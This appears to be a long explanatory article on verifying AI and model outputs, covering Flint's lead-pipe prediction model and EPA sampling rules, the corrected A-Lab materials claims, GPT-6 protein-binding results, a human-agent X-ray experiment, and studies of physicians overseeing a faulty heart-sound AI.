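The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had sued over Flint's water with local residents and pastors and reached a settlement in 2017. In February 2019 the city agreed to return to using the model. According to NRDC's *Flint Safe Water Case Update*, crews would first dig at up to 5,200 addresses that the model ranked as most likely to have hazardous lines. A federal court adopted the change in March.

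BlueConduit's *MLive* (2019), a company post about a local news story, gives a hit rate of 64% for homes on the priority list that year and 3% for homes off it. The company has an interest in these numbers, though the news story's account of the improvement came from an NRDC lawyer. The city also kept digging at homes off the list, so its overall rate for the year was below 64%. By the time of the post, crews had checked 3,863 homes and replaced 1,413 lines, or 37%.

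### Lead where the model predicts none

A hit rate leaves out the homes where nobody dug, so a model that flagged only the 100 most obvious homes in Flint could have a hit rate of 100% and still miss thousands of lead pipes.

Digging only at flagged homes also weakens the feedback, because the model learns from what crews find. If crews never visit homes predicted to be safe, the new data can't correct wrong predictions about those homes. This is why the inspection rule in ActiveRemediation chooses homes partly at random. But the rule favours homes with uncertain predictions, so it will seldom choose one with a predicted risk of 2%, and it isn't designed to certify that such homes are safe.

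AECOM's wasteful digging in 2018 supplied some of the missing evidence. Webb and colleagues list the five voting precincts where crews dug most that year. Based on the model's predictions, 1,565 digs there should have turned up about 300 hazardous lines. Crews found about 130, so these low-risk areas had even less lead than predicted. Where the model predicted the most lead, the few digs that took place found slightly more than expected. The model had ranked the areas well, but its probabilities were too high in low-risk areas and slightly too low in high-risk ones. Crews sent only to high-risk homes could not have discovered the error in the low-risk areas.

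Even the 3% hit rate for off-list homes in 2019 amounted to roughly 50 hazardous lines. In 2020 the city asked to skip two neighbourhoods with 180 homes, because records indicated that the houses dated from the 1990s or later. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan refused in its *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Fourth Motion to Enforce Settlement Agreement* (2020). Crews had already dug at 100 homes elsewhere in Flint that records dated to 2000 or later, and had found lead at two. In the two neighbourhoods, three of eight earlier digs had led to replacements, and the model predicted hazardous lines at 48 of the 180 addresses. The court held that the likelihood of finding lead "addresses only the question of priority" and did not excuse the city from digging.

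That is probably the safest way to use such a model. The model only sets the order of visits, and because crews eventually visit everyone, its mistakes can delay the discovery of a pipe but not prevent it. By October 2020 Flint had replaced 9,736 lines. It replaced almost 1,900 more by the end, although the totals don't separate homes that the model had ranked low from homes where the owner was slow to give permission. The whole effort took ten years and, according to the State of Michigan (2026), cost roughly $140 million.

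### Random checks on supposedly safe lines

A water utility that can't dig up every line can check a random sample of the ones it believes are safe. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires this in its October 2024 regulation, the Lead and Copper Rule Improvements, and describes the procedure in a fact sheet (EPA, 2024).

The utility first lists every line that its inventory classes as "non-lead". It may then exclude lines already seen at two points, lines that replaced hazardous ones, and lines recorded as installed after a lead ban (the federal ban took effect in June 1988). The rest form the validation pool. The utility picks lines from the pool at random and inspects the outside of each pipe at at least two points. If the utility and the homeowner each own part of the line, one point must be on each part.

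Checking only one part of a water line can miss lead in the other. In Flint's comparison of records with real pipes, about 3,700 lines had copper in the private part, and 59% of those had lead in the public part. An inspector who looked only at the pipe entering the basement would have missed that lead.

The number of inspections depends on the size of the pool. The right-hand column below, calculated from the rule's numbers, gives the largest number of lead lines that could plausibly remain, at 95% confidence, if the inspections found none.

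| Lines in the pool | Inspections required | Lead lines that could remain after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,500 | 20% of the pool | about 13 in a pool of 1,000 |
| 1,500 to 2,000 | 322 | about 16 in 2,000 |
| 2,001 to 3,000 | 341 | about 24 in 3,000 |
| 3,001 to 4,000 | 351 | about 32 in 4,000 |
| 4,001 to 6,000 | 361 | about 48 in 6,000 |
| 6,001 to 10,000 | 371 | about 80 in 10,000 |
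| 10,001 to 50,000 | 381 | about 390 in 50,000 |
| Over 50,000 | 384 | about 470 in 60,000 |

To see where the last row comes from, suppose that a share q of the pool contains lead. The chance that one random inspection finds no lead is 1 − q, and the chance that 384 in a row find none is (1 − q)³⁸⁴. This falls to 5% when q is about 0.78%, so if more than 0.78% of the lines contained lead, a clean result would happen less than one time in 20. In a pool of 60,000, 0.78% is roughly 470 lines. The sample can't show whether the true number is zero or close to 470.

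The standard formula gives 384 as the sample size for estimating an unknown share to within five percentage points at 95% confidence, which is precise enough for an opinion poll. A sample with no lead pipes gives a much tighter limit than five points, but the limit is a percentage, so the number of homes that could still have lead pipes grows with the size of the city. To lower that limit from 470 lines to 60, a utility with 60,000 lines in its pool would need almost 3,000 clean inspections. Cheaper inspection methods would help, and Water Online's *EPA Hosts First-Ever Public Demonstration Of Emerging Technologies* describes an event in New Jersey where the agency demonstrated methods that might identify lead lines with less digging.

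Small systems have the reverse problem, because lead lines missed at only a few homes can be a large share of the village. If a village with 100 lines in its pool inspects 20 and finds no lead, that result is compatible with as many as 12 lead lines among the other 80.

All these figures depend on the sample being random, and refusals can undermine that. When a utility can't get the access it needs to private property, it picks another line at random. Homes where nobody answers the door may differ from the rest, for instance by being rented or run-down more often, and a random replacement doesn't correct for this.

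When an inspection does find lead, the utility must tell the state where the line is and which method had wrongly classified it as safe. The utility should then work out whether the mistake was isolated or the method is unreliable. If the method is unreliable, the utility may have to move other lines back to "unknown". EPA's rule also requires utilities to update their replacement plans every year, including any new strategy for identifying pipes that the validation results suggest. The finding thus casts doubt on every line classified in the same way, much as a surprising dig in Flint changed the model's predictions for similar homes. Most utilities have until the end of 2034 to complete the validation.

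### The 2026 guidance on AI models

The EPA's August 2026 guidance on compiling these inventories, *LCRI Service Line Inventories*, encourages utilities to use predictive models, including AI, and state regulators to allow them. It calls models a "low-burden" way to build an inventory without digging at every home.

The guidance still calls for physical inspection of pipes. In its main example of a simple model, a utility inspects a random sample of its unknown lines, and if all are free of lead, it may class the rest as non-lead with the regulator's approval. If the sample does contain lead, the utility may have to model parts of the system separately or use another method. Lines that a model has classed as non-lead go into the validation pool like any others and are subject to random two-point inspections. A utility that completed equally strict inspections before November 2027 can get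 a waiver, so it can use the same digs to test the model and satisfy the rule.

The same requirement applies to human expertise. In another example from the guidance, a water operator with 23 years of experience signs a statement that he and his colleagues have never come across a lead line. The regulator accepts this as grounds for classifying the whole system as non-lead, but the utility must still inspect a random 20% of its lines.

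One invented example is harder to reconcile with what crews found in Flint. A utility serves 100 homes built after a local ban on lead lines but has installation records for only 70. The guidance lets it infer that the other 30 are also safe and leave all 100 out of the validation pool. The inference is reasonable, and 70 matching records are better evidence than Flint had. But Flint's crews found lead at two of 100 homes that should have been too new to have any, and random inspections would miss any lead lines at the utility's 100 homes because they cover only the pool.

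Environmental activists see work-arounds in the EPA's lead pipe guidance that could delay the removal of lead pipes (Willson, *EPA finalizes lead pipe guidance over enviro objections*, 2026). In September 2026, thousands of water systems still did not know where their lead pipes were (Associated Press, *The push to remove lead pipes is on*, 2026), so they need a faster way to find them.

Some states are more open about the uncertainty that remains after a clean sample. In North Carolina, according to BlueConduit, a utility that finds no lead in its sample must state that it is 95% confident that less than 1% of its lines contain lead. It may then list the lines as "Non-Lead". A resident who looks up an address in the inventory would see that label, which sounds much more certain than the utility's statement.

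### Detroit's 384 inspections

Detroit adopted BlueConduit's model in 2021, before the federal validation rule existed. Michigan required every water utility with lead lines to submit a full inventory of its materials by January 2025 and encouraged predictive modelling. City of Detroit's *Detroit’s lead service line replacement program to use cost-efficient location technology* (2021) announced that the city would dig at 384 stop boxes, the shut-off valves on service lines, instead of more than 300,000. It estimated the saving at $165 million, or about $550 for each hole avoided.

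The EPA's table gives the same number, but its sample is meant to check lines that a utility already believes to be safe. Detroit expected about 80,000 lead lines, more than a quarter of the total, and planned to feed its 384 results into the model along with property and permit data. If the city chose the stop boxes at random, it could expect to find lead at about 100 of them, enough to estimate the citywide total to within about 13,000 lines either way. But 384 inspections provide very little information about any particular street, so the predictions for individual homes had to come mostly from the property data and the model.

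The 384 results also can't independently test a model that has learned from them. Detroit would need a fresh random sample of its supposedly safe lines to find out how often they contain lead. The federal rule now requires such a sample, and the minimum for a pool of more than 50,000 lines is also 384.

The announcement described a plan and gave no results, so it doesn't show whether the model worked as well in Detroit as in Flint. Engineers would use the predictions as one input when planning which water mains to replace. Crews replacing a main would still have to dig at every stop box and look at the pipe, because Michigan does not allow a lead service line to be connected to a new main.

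## AI-designed materials and proteins tested in the laboratory

Once a crew has exposed a water pipe, anyone who knows metals can tell whether it is lead. Laboratory evidence is often harder to interpret. To identify what is in a powder, a chemist takes an X-ray measurement, which produces a graph, and someone has to work out which compounds would produce that graph. If software does this and nobody examines its answer, the laboratory has made a physical measurement but may have done little to verify what the powder contains.

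The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, uses robots to mix powders, heat them in furnaces and X-ray the products. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported that the lab had made 41 of the 58 new inorganic compounds it attempted in 17 days. Chemists outside the project examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the 41 was new. In January 2026 the team corrected the paper to report 36 successes among 57 targets and replaced "novel" in its title with "inorganic".

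### How software identified the powders

Atoms in a crystal form a repeating arrangement, with layers at fixed distances. X-rays reflect off successive layers, and the reflections reinforce each other only at certain angles. For layers a distance d apart and X-rays of wavelength λ, the first such angle θ satisfies:

λ = 2d sin θ

Many laboratory machines use X-rays with a wavelength of 1.54 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). Layers of atoms 4.2 ångströms apart reflect these X-rays at about 10.6°, and the peak appears at 21.1° on the graph because the machines plot twice the angle. A powder contains tiny crystals facing in every direction, so a single scan picks up peaks from each set of layers. The positions of the peaks depend on the distances between layers, and their heights depend on the types and positions of the atoms.

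If a powder contains several compounds, their peaks appear on the same graph. Chemists separate them using Rietveld refinement. They assume a list of compounds, calculate the graph that mixture would produce, and adjust details such as the layer spacings and proportions until the calculated graph matches the measured one as closely as possible. A close match means that the assumed compounds could explain the data, but a different list might fit equally well.

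The A-Lab automates all of this. The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, reports that the laboratory had no earlier measurements of its targets, so the team simulated the expected graphs from computer predictions of their structures. A neural network trained on simulated graphs identified the compounds in each powder. Its confidence in an answer was the share of 100 variants of the network that agreed. A second program then did the refinement to minimize the mismatch between the calculated and measured graphs. If the target seemed to make up more than half of the powder, the laboratory stopped working on it. Otherwise it tried another recipe.

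Although software read the graphs, the measurements still revealed many wrong proposals. The laboratory failed to make 17 targets, and some of these failures exposed mistakes in the predictions. For instance, every attempt to make one lanthanum manganese oxide produced a different, well-known compound that the calculations had classed as highly unstable.

False successes were harder to catch, because the laboratory stopped working on a target once the software reported a success. It made 353 attempts at 57 targets, or about six for each. If the software misread one failed attempt in 20 as a success, a rate chosen only for illustration, a target that nobody could make would have about a 26% chance of a false success within six attempts. No further experiments would correct the error, so somebody has to recheck the reported successes.

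### Peaks that were missing or unexplained

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticised the paper on social media soon after it came out. He then worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others on a full analysis. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined 43 compounds, the original 41 and two more that the laboratory had made with human help. The A-Lab team had classed 36 of these as full successes, with the target making up more than half of the powder. The analysis found at least one of the following problems in 35 of the 36.

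| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated graph fits the measured one very poorly | 18 |
| The structure in the team's data files differs from the predicted one | 8 |
| A known disordered version exists, and nothing shows that the atoms are ordered as predicted | 24 |
| The compound was already known | 3 |

The most common problem concerns how atoms are ordered in a crystal. If a crystal contains both magnesium and nickel, each metal may have its own positions (an ordered structure), or the two may share positions at random (a disordered one). The Materials Project, the database that supplied the targets, lists only ordered structures because disordered ones are difficult to compute. Many of its "new" compounds were therefore ordered versions of materials that chemists already knew in disordered form.

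One target was an ordered oxide with three magnesium atoms for each nickel atom. An ordered crystal would have produced a peak near 21.1°, but the measured graph had no peak there. The spacing in the team's data file was 4.203 ångströms, about a quarter of the way from that of pure magnesium oxide (4.214) to that of pure nickel oxide (4.172). This is as expected for a random mixture in which one in four metal atoms is nickel, a kind of mixture chemists had studied for years.

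This compound could be identified from its graph, but some others could not. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally, so the ordered and disordered versions of a lead oxide containing both metals have nearly identical graphs. For an oxide of magnesium, copper and vanadium, the peak that would have distinguished the new version from the known one was at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans began at 10°.

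The A-Lab's measurements were new evidence, but its software interpreted them using an assumption from the prediction being tested. The predicted compound and the X-ray diffraction pattern used to identify it came from the same computed structure. If the database wrongly showed the atoms in an ordered arrangement, the expected pattern contained the same mistake. Where order makes little difference to the peaks, the measured pattern still looked like a good match.

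A chemist could have spotted many of the very poor fits by eye. For a barium oxide containing zirconium and tin, the team's fit left several large peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues accounted for all the obvious peaks with two of the starting ingredients and two known compounds. They argue that no single number for the mismatch can replace a chemist's judgement. A program that only minimises the total mismatch treats a small missing peak, which may rule out the proposed structure, the same as an impurity peak of equal size, which may hardly matter.

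People examined some of the graphs before publication. When the automated fit was poor and the team suspected disorder, they tried a disordered version of the target and counted a match as a success. Leeman and colleagues found eight cases of a substituted structure, and in most of them the disordered version was already known. Besides trying to make the target fit, the team should have checked whether a known material, or a mixture of several, fitted equally well.

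The critique also has limits. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from images in the paper's supplement, and they don't claim that their own fits are definitive. For many compounds, they matched only the main peaks to known materials. Those matches are enough to show that the paper had not established its discoveries, but they don't always identify the powder.

### The correction of 2026

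Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied to Palgrave in December 2023 with additional data. According to Chemistry World (2024), Ceder accepted that a human could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. That is a reasonable defence of the automation, but it does little to support the claim to have discovered 41 compounds, because the truth of that claim doesn't depend on whether a human or a machine analyses the data.

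The *Author Correction* by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues states that the team had meant the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". That is hard to square with the original title, or with the choice of targets that were missing from the main database of known crystals. One compound was not even new to the platform, because it had been in the training data by mistake, and the team removed it. They refitted the graphs of the other 40 reported successes by hand and compared each target with known alternatives. They confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive, and outside reviewers assessed this work for the journal Nature. (These are not the same 36 compounds that Leeman and colleagues tabulated.)

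The same X-ray data give two different hit rates. By the team's count, the software was right about 36 of 40 compounds, or 90%. Leeman and colleagues accept that the laboratory made three of the 43 compounds as predicted, or 7%, and all three were already in the literature. Much of the gap comes from different definitions of making the target. In the corrected paper, the team counts versions with partly disordered atoms. Leeman and colleagues reject this because order affects properties such as magnetism and conductivity, and because the disordered versions were already known.

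They also disagree about what was in some of the powders. The later refits deserve more weight, because the team had the original data and reviewers checked the results. But diffraction doesn't measure a sample's chemical composition directly, and Leeman and colleagues consider measuring it separately just as important for a new material. The corrected paper recommends adding techniques such as electron microscopy and mass spectrometry.

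A proper human check would have slowed the laboratory very little. Software could have steered all 353 experiments while chemists read just the 40 or so graphs behind the claimed successes. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that many of the graphs for supposedly different products were identical, which a specialist could have noticed quickly. The correction came almost 26 months after the paper appeared. Three months later, *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (Dairaghi, 2026) still described some of the A-Lab's compounds as possibly new to science. The correction was possible only because the team had published its graphs and outsiders could reread them.

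### Testing whether a designed protein binds

Only 30% of the A-Lab's recipes produced their target, which was tolerable because the robots could run about 21 experiments a day. Protein designers accept even lower success rates. They often want a small protein that attaches to a particular target in the body, and most designs don't attach to that target.

A binding assay tests this directly. In a common version, technicians fix the target protein to a sensor and wash a solution of the designed protein over it. If the designed protein sticks, the signal rises, and when they rinse the sensor with plain liquid, the signal falls at a speed that depends on how tightly the two hold together. The share of target molecules occupied, once things settle, is:

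share occupied = C / (C + K)

The dissociation constant, K, is the concentration of the designed protein at which half of the target molecules are occupied, so a low K means tight binding. At a concentration of 100 units, a protein with a K of 10 units occupies 91% of the target and one with a K of 1,000 units occupies 9%. At 1,000 units, the weaker protein occupies 50%, so whether a design counts as a binder depends partly on the concentration the laboratory used.

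On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported evidence of binding across five targets. GPT-6.2, a general-purpose model, designed the proteins by reasoning and writing code, and a partner company, Onava, made and tested them. Faisal's *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (2026) reports that 35 of 322 designs bound, a hit rate of 10.9%. The Japanese news site oaoage gives the number for each target in *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

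| Target | Role in the body | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| IL-17A | promotes inflammation | 18 |
| VEGF-A | promotes the growth of blood vessels | 8 |
| PD-L1 | restrains immune cells, and helps some tumours evade them | 5 |
| IL-7Rα | receives a signal that immune cells need | 3 |
| TrkA | receives a nerve growth signal | 1 |

GPT-6.2 proposed three-dimensional shapes to fit each target, and specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). The 10.9% hit rate is therefore a result for all the models combined, not GPT-6.2 alone. The specialised model RFdiffusion had a hit rate of 19% in its original paper, although tests with different targets and concentrations are not strictly comparable.

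In a second experiment, models rewrote parts of antibodies and nanobodies (small antibody fragments), with a much higher success rate. 凤凰网 reports that 128 of 182 new sequences for nanobody binding loops bound their target, and 179 of 272 redesigned antibody fragments could still bind. This task was easier than designing a binder from scratch because the designs started from proteins that already worked.

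OpenAI also reported that 43.7% of its latest internal model's designs met the requirements of a benchmark called MotifBench, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. Software assessed the designs, and nobody has yet confirmed the score in the laboratory. The A-Lab's first set of results also relied on software to check the output of other software.

### Why an 11% hit rate can be good enough

If each design binds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n designs binds is:

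1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a hit rate of 10.9%, a laboratory needs to test 26 designs for a 95% chance of finding at least one binder. If each test cost a hypothetical $100, finding a binder would cost about $920 on average. In the year they ignored the model, Flint's crews had a slightly better hit rate, 15%, and the city spent about $22,000 for each pipe replaced.

Misses also matter less in protein design than in Flint's search for lead pipes. Flint had to find every pipe, but a protein designer may need only one good binder. It therefore does little harm if a test overlooks a few good binders, or if a model fails to propose most of the proteins that would work. False positives do more harm, because the laboratory will spend time and money developing them.

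Hit rates differed widely between targets. If Onava tested about 64 designs against each of the five, the hit rate would be 28% for IL-17A and under 2% for TrkA. A laboratory facing a target as hard as TrkA would then need about 190 designs for the same 95% chance.

A single hit is also weak evidence. If the assay gave a false positive for one non-binder in 100 (again an invented figure), 64 useless designs would have a 47% chance of producing at least one apparent binder. At that rate, about three of the 35 hits would be false. Repeating the test on 35 proteins is cheap, and laboratories can run it alongside a protein known to bind and another known not to. These controls are a large part of why a binding assay is more decisive than the A-Lab's graphs. Software processes the sensor's signal too, but its task is much narrower, and the controls show whether its results are correct.

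Most of the work of making a drug remains after a positive result. oaoage notes that tests of specificity, stability, biological activity and safety come later. A protein that sticks to PD-L1 may also stick to many other proteins, or fall apart in the body. It may also attach to a part of PD-L1 that plays no role in restraining immune cells, and so pass the binding test but have no effect on a tumour. Although the assay can reliably reject designs that don't bind, it can't show that any of the 35 would be useful.

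### A scientist watching the results arrive

The A-Lab's specialists fully reviewed the graphs after the experiments ended, but at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, a scientist watched the results while a team of AI agents ran the X-ray machine. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments that took more than 50 active hours. The team mapped films of tiny rods to find where the rods stood upright and where they lay flat. A lead agent took instructions from the scientist and passed work to four specialist agents, which operated the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next, and drew live plots.

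The researchers kept every message and used another AI model to identify, for each correction, who made the error, who caught it and who fixed it. Their three experiments had 392 corrections in total.

| | Errors introduced | Errors caught first |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 21 | 57 |
| Lead agent | 190 | 176 |
| Four specialist agents | 145 | 159 |
| Source not identified | 36 | n/a |

The lead agent sent about 70% of the messages, so its large number of errors doesn't mean it was especially careless. It caught 88 of its own errors. More than a third of all corrections needed no repair, because someone had only misread a result or made a mistaken statement. Agents made nearly all the other repairs, and the scientist reported only one fix. In 59–68% of corrections, depending on the experiment, at least two participants were involved in making, catching or fixing the error.

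The scientist caught 53 of the agents' 335 known errors (16%), many of them from the plots. In one case, the scientist had asked for measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent confirmed that the setting was correct. The scientist saw that the plotted points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, and the agent that chose positions then found that its code was not applying the setting. In another case, the measurements had drifted towards regions of upright rods when the scientist wanted flat ones. The scientist also noticed that the software was reporting rod directions where the data had no valid peaks, a problem similar to the one at the A-Lab.

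Agents tended to find problems by reading code and logs, which can be correct even when the experiment goes wrong. The scientist looked at what the instrument had produced and knew roughly what a sensible result would look like. This check was a second reading of the measurements, helped by knowledge that the agents lacked or had not applied, but it depended on plots that one of the agents had drawn. Someone reading a plot notices a strange value but will probably miss an error that produces a plausible one.

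The plots also helped the agents. The scientist once noticed an extra peak in a single measurement, and the analysis agent's first script failed to find it. The agent then looked at an image of that measurement plotted over neighbouring ones, saw roughly where the peak was, and wrote a second script that located it. The team used the peak to guide later measurements.

The agents also caught 19 of the scientist's 21 errors, including a wrong data folder and a value off by a factor of ten. The scientist had also given the nominal distance between the sample and the detector, and the analysis agent used a measurement of silver behenate, a reference material with known spacings, to show that this distance was inaccurate.

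The counts depend on labels assigned by a model, although two models from another company confirmed 84% and 79% of the correction histories, and a human annotator confirmed 18 of 21. More seriously, the counts cover only errors that somebody noticed. The number of unnoticed errors is unknown, so the 16% is not a detection rate. It also comes from a single scientist at one instrument. Finding the unnoticed errors would take a separate review of the raw measurements and the logs. Luthra and colleagues cite a study of AI systems that carry out research and write it up, in which failures were often hard to detect from the finished papers and much easier to find with the full logs and code.

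## Heart sounds checked by ear and by ultrasound

If a heart valve doesn't open fully or close tightly, the blood flowing through it becomes turbulent, and a doctor with a stethoscope may hear a murmur. Digital stethoscopes can record the sound and pass it to an AI model, which labels it normal or abnormal. A doctor can check the label by listening to the same recording, which is a second reading, or by sending the patient for an echocardiogram, a physical check that uses ultrasound to show the valves moving.

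### Doctors and an AI that kept getting worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested the second reading in a randomised experiment, which npj Digital Medicine published in November as *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 30 physicians, 19 of whom still worked under supervision, and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds with an AI's help. The participants wore headphones, could replay each recording as often as they liked, and saw two visual displays of the sound.

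The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but they had edited its answers by hand so that its accuracy fell over four blocks of ten recordings. Half the recordings in each block were abnormal.

| Block | Correct AI answers | Normal sounds labelled abnormal | Abnormal sounds labelled normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
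| 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In the last block, the displays also came from a different recording than the sound, which was a further sign that something had broken.

The physicians' accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI alone. In the other three they did better than the AI but worse than physicians working without it. The unaided results come from the half of the group who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Their unaided accuracy stayed roughly level throughout, so the recordings had not become harder.

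Every AI answer in the last block was wrong, so the 58% is also the share of the AI's errors that the physicians caught, compared with the 50% they would have caught by tossing a coin.

After the AI had been wrong ten times in a row, only six of the 48 participants reported a decline in its reliability. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed one.

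### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Having half the checkers answer first tested cognitive forcing, which means making the checker commit to an answer before seeing the model's. The idea comes from medicine, where many diagnostic errors result from faulty reasoning by doctors who have the necessary knowledge. Checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" are meant to make these doctors stop and think.

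The best-known evidence that this works with AI comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which uses the term more broadly, for anything that interrupts a quick judgement. Its 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

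On the questions that the AI got wrong, 49% of people working without it picked the right ingredient. That fell to 8% among people who saw the AI's suggestion immediately, and to 27% among those given some form of forcing. Forcing recovered a bit less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's bad advice. Over all the questions, forcing made no difference (57% against 56%). The three kinds of forcing had similar effects, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first.

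Experts may behave differently from people doing a short online task for $2.50. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. Eight of them had to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's. These eight agreed with 65% of the findings the AI flagged, compared with 71% for those who saw its answer from the start. On the findings where experts were most likely to agree with each other, answering first raised accuracy from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 96% to 94% when the AI was right. The AI was usually right, so answering first did not improve accuracy overall. It made the radiologists harder to persuade, and they changed their minds in only about 5% of the cases where they disagreed with the AI.

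With heart sounds, forcing physicians to answer first didn't help even when the AI was always wrong. In the last block, those who answered first scored 52% and the others 65%, the reverse of what Schlicker and colleagues had predicted. This doesn't establish that forcing does harm, because scores varied so much within each group of 24 that the 12.5-point gap has a margin of error of about 14 points. The pattern of accuracy over the four blocks differed significantly between the groups, but their average accuracy over the whole session was about the same.

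*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites another failure. In a study of psychiatric decisions about patients' risk of violence, none of three kinds of forcing reduced bias among 373 participants. Forcing worked least well for people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had likewise found a larger average benefit for people who do enjoy it.

### Why forcing may have failed

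Forcing works only if the checker forms an independent answer and keeps it when it is better than the AI's. The physicians did form independent answers, since their unaided accuracy held up. In the last block, every correct first answer contradicted the AI, so accuracy fell between the first and final answers because physicians abandoned correct answers.

The veterinary radiologists had hardly ever done that. They had a median of nine years' experience and were doing their normal work, while nearly half the participants in the heart-sound study had no professional experience. Those participants rated their own stethoscope skills at 3 out of 5 on average. This may explain the difference, although the two studies also used different tasks and AIs.

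Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves when they should have doubted the AI. The physicians' confidence in their own first answers fell during the session, although those answers stayed just as accurate, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI.

Given what they had heard about the AI, some of this deference was reasonable. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time alone, the AI is right 96% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 22.4% of recordings:

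- On 19.2% (0.2 × 0.96), the AI is right and the doctor is wrong.
- On 3.2% (0.8 × 0.04), the doctor is right and the AI is wrong.

So when the doctor and the AI disagree, the doctor will be right only one time in seven. A doctor who believes the 96% figure should defer to the AI, even after answering first.

But the doctor should also notice how often their answer differs from the AI's. The two would disagree on about two recordings in ten with a working AI, and on eight with an AI that is always wrong. With a working AI, eight or more disagreements would occur in only about one in 5,000 blocks of ten recordings. Forcing gives the doctor a first answer to compare with the AI's each time, but nobody in the experiment was assigned to count the disagreements. Software can keep this count much more easily than someone concentrating on a murmur.

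Doctors may not notice that a model is wrong even after seeing what happens to their patients. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 physicians decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to the drug and half less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered in both groups. The physicians learned each patient's outcome immediately after deciding, but they still gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. On a 100-point scale, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating for both was 50.

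Each outcome gave those physicians new but weak evidence, because the patient might have recovered anyway. Only a comparison of the totals could reveal the problem with the labels. Schlicker and colleagues make the related proposal that, in real clinics, hospitals and developers should monitor AI systems across many patients instead of leaving the job to a busy doctor.

Five of the ten recordings in each block were abnormal. The AI in the experiment labelled six, seven, six and then five as abnormal across the four blocks, so someone monitoring only its rate of abnormal results would have thought the last block was its best.

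### How far the experiment applies to clinics

The participants had no patient present, no blood pressure reading and nobody to ask for a second opinion. A doctor in a clinic would have more information, but also less time and other things to do. Real faults are also likely to be subtler than a fall from 90% to 0% within 40 recordings, which could make them harder to notice, although a doctor who uses the same system for months has longer to become suspicious. In the last block, the AI's total failure coincided with the mismatched displays, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

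Schlicker and colleagues found no effect of experience, but only 11 of their participants were experienced physicians. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with a simulated AI. When the AI's suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A more senior group might therefore have resisted the faulty heart-sound AI better, but probably not completely.

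The answers treated as correct are also in some doubt. The recordings came from an open dataset, and McDonald, Gales and colleagues (2026) note in *Development and validation of AI-Enhanced auscultation for valvular heart disease screening* that the available open datasets of heart sounds lack confirmation by ultrasound. Some of the physicians' answers that were counted as errors may therefore have been right. This can't explain the fall in accuracy, because unaided answers to the same recordings showed no such fall.

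### Listening to the recording, scored by ultrasound

McDonald and colleagues had an echocardiogram for every patient. They trained a model to predict the result of the scan from stethoscope recordings, and tested it on 263 patients. Fourteen British GPs then listened to the same recordings and decided whether each patient had significant valve disease. Taking the majority view where several GPs had heard the same patient, they detected 62% of the cases and correctly cleared 64% of the other patients. The model detected 72% and cleared 82%. (The researchers picked the model's cut-off afterwards, which may flatter it slightly.)

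The GPs did not see the model's answers, so the study compared them with the model rather than testing how well they could check it. But the results suggest what would happen if a clinic ordered a scan only when the model flagged a recording and a GP, after listening to it, agreed. The clinic could find at most 62% of cases. If the GPs' mistakes and the model's were unrelated, it would find 45% (0.72 × 0.62), so the check would discard more than a third of the cases the model had found. The check would also cut false flags by nearly two-thirds, which is useful if scans are scarce. The results would also depend on which GP did the checking, since two GPs who heard the same 26 patients agreed on only 17.

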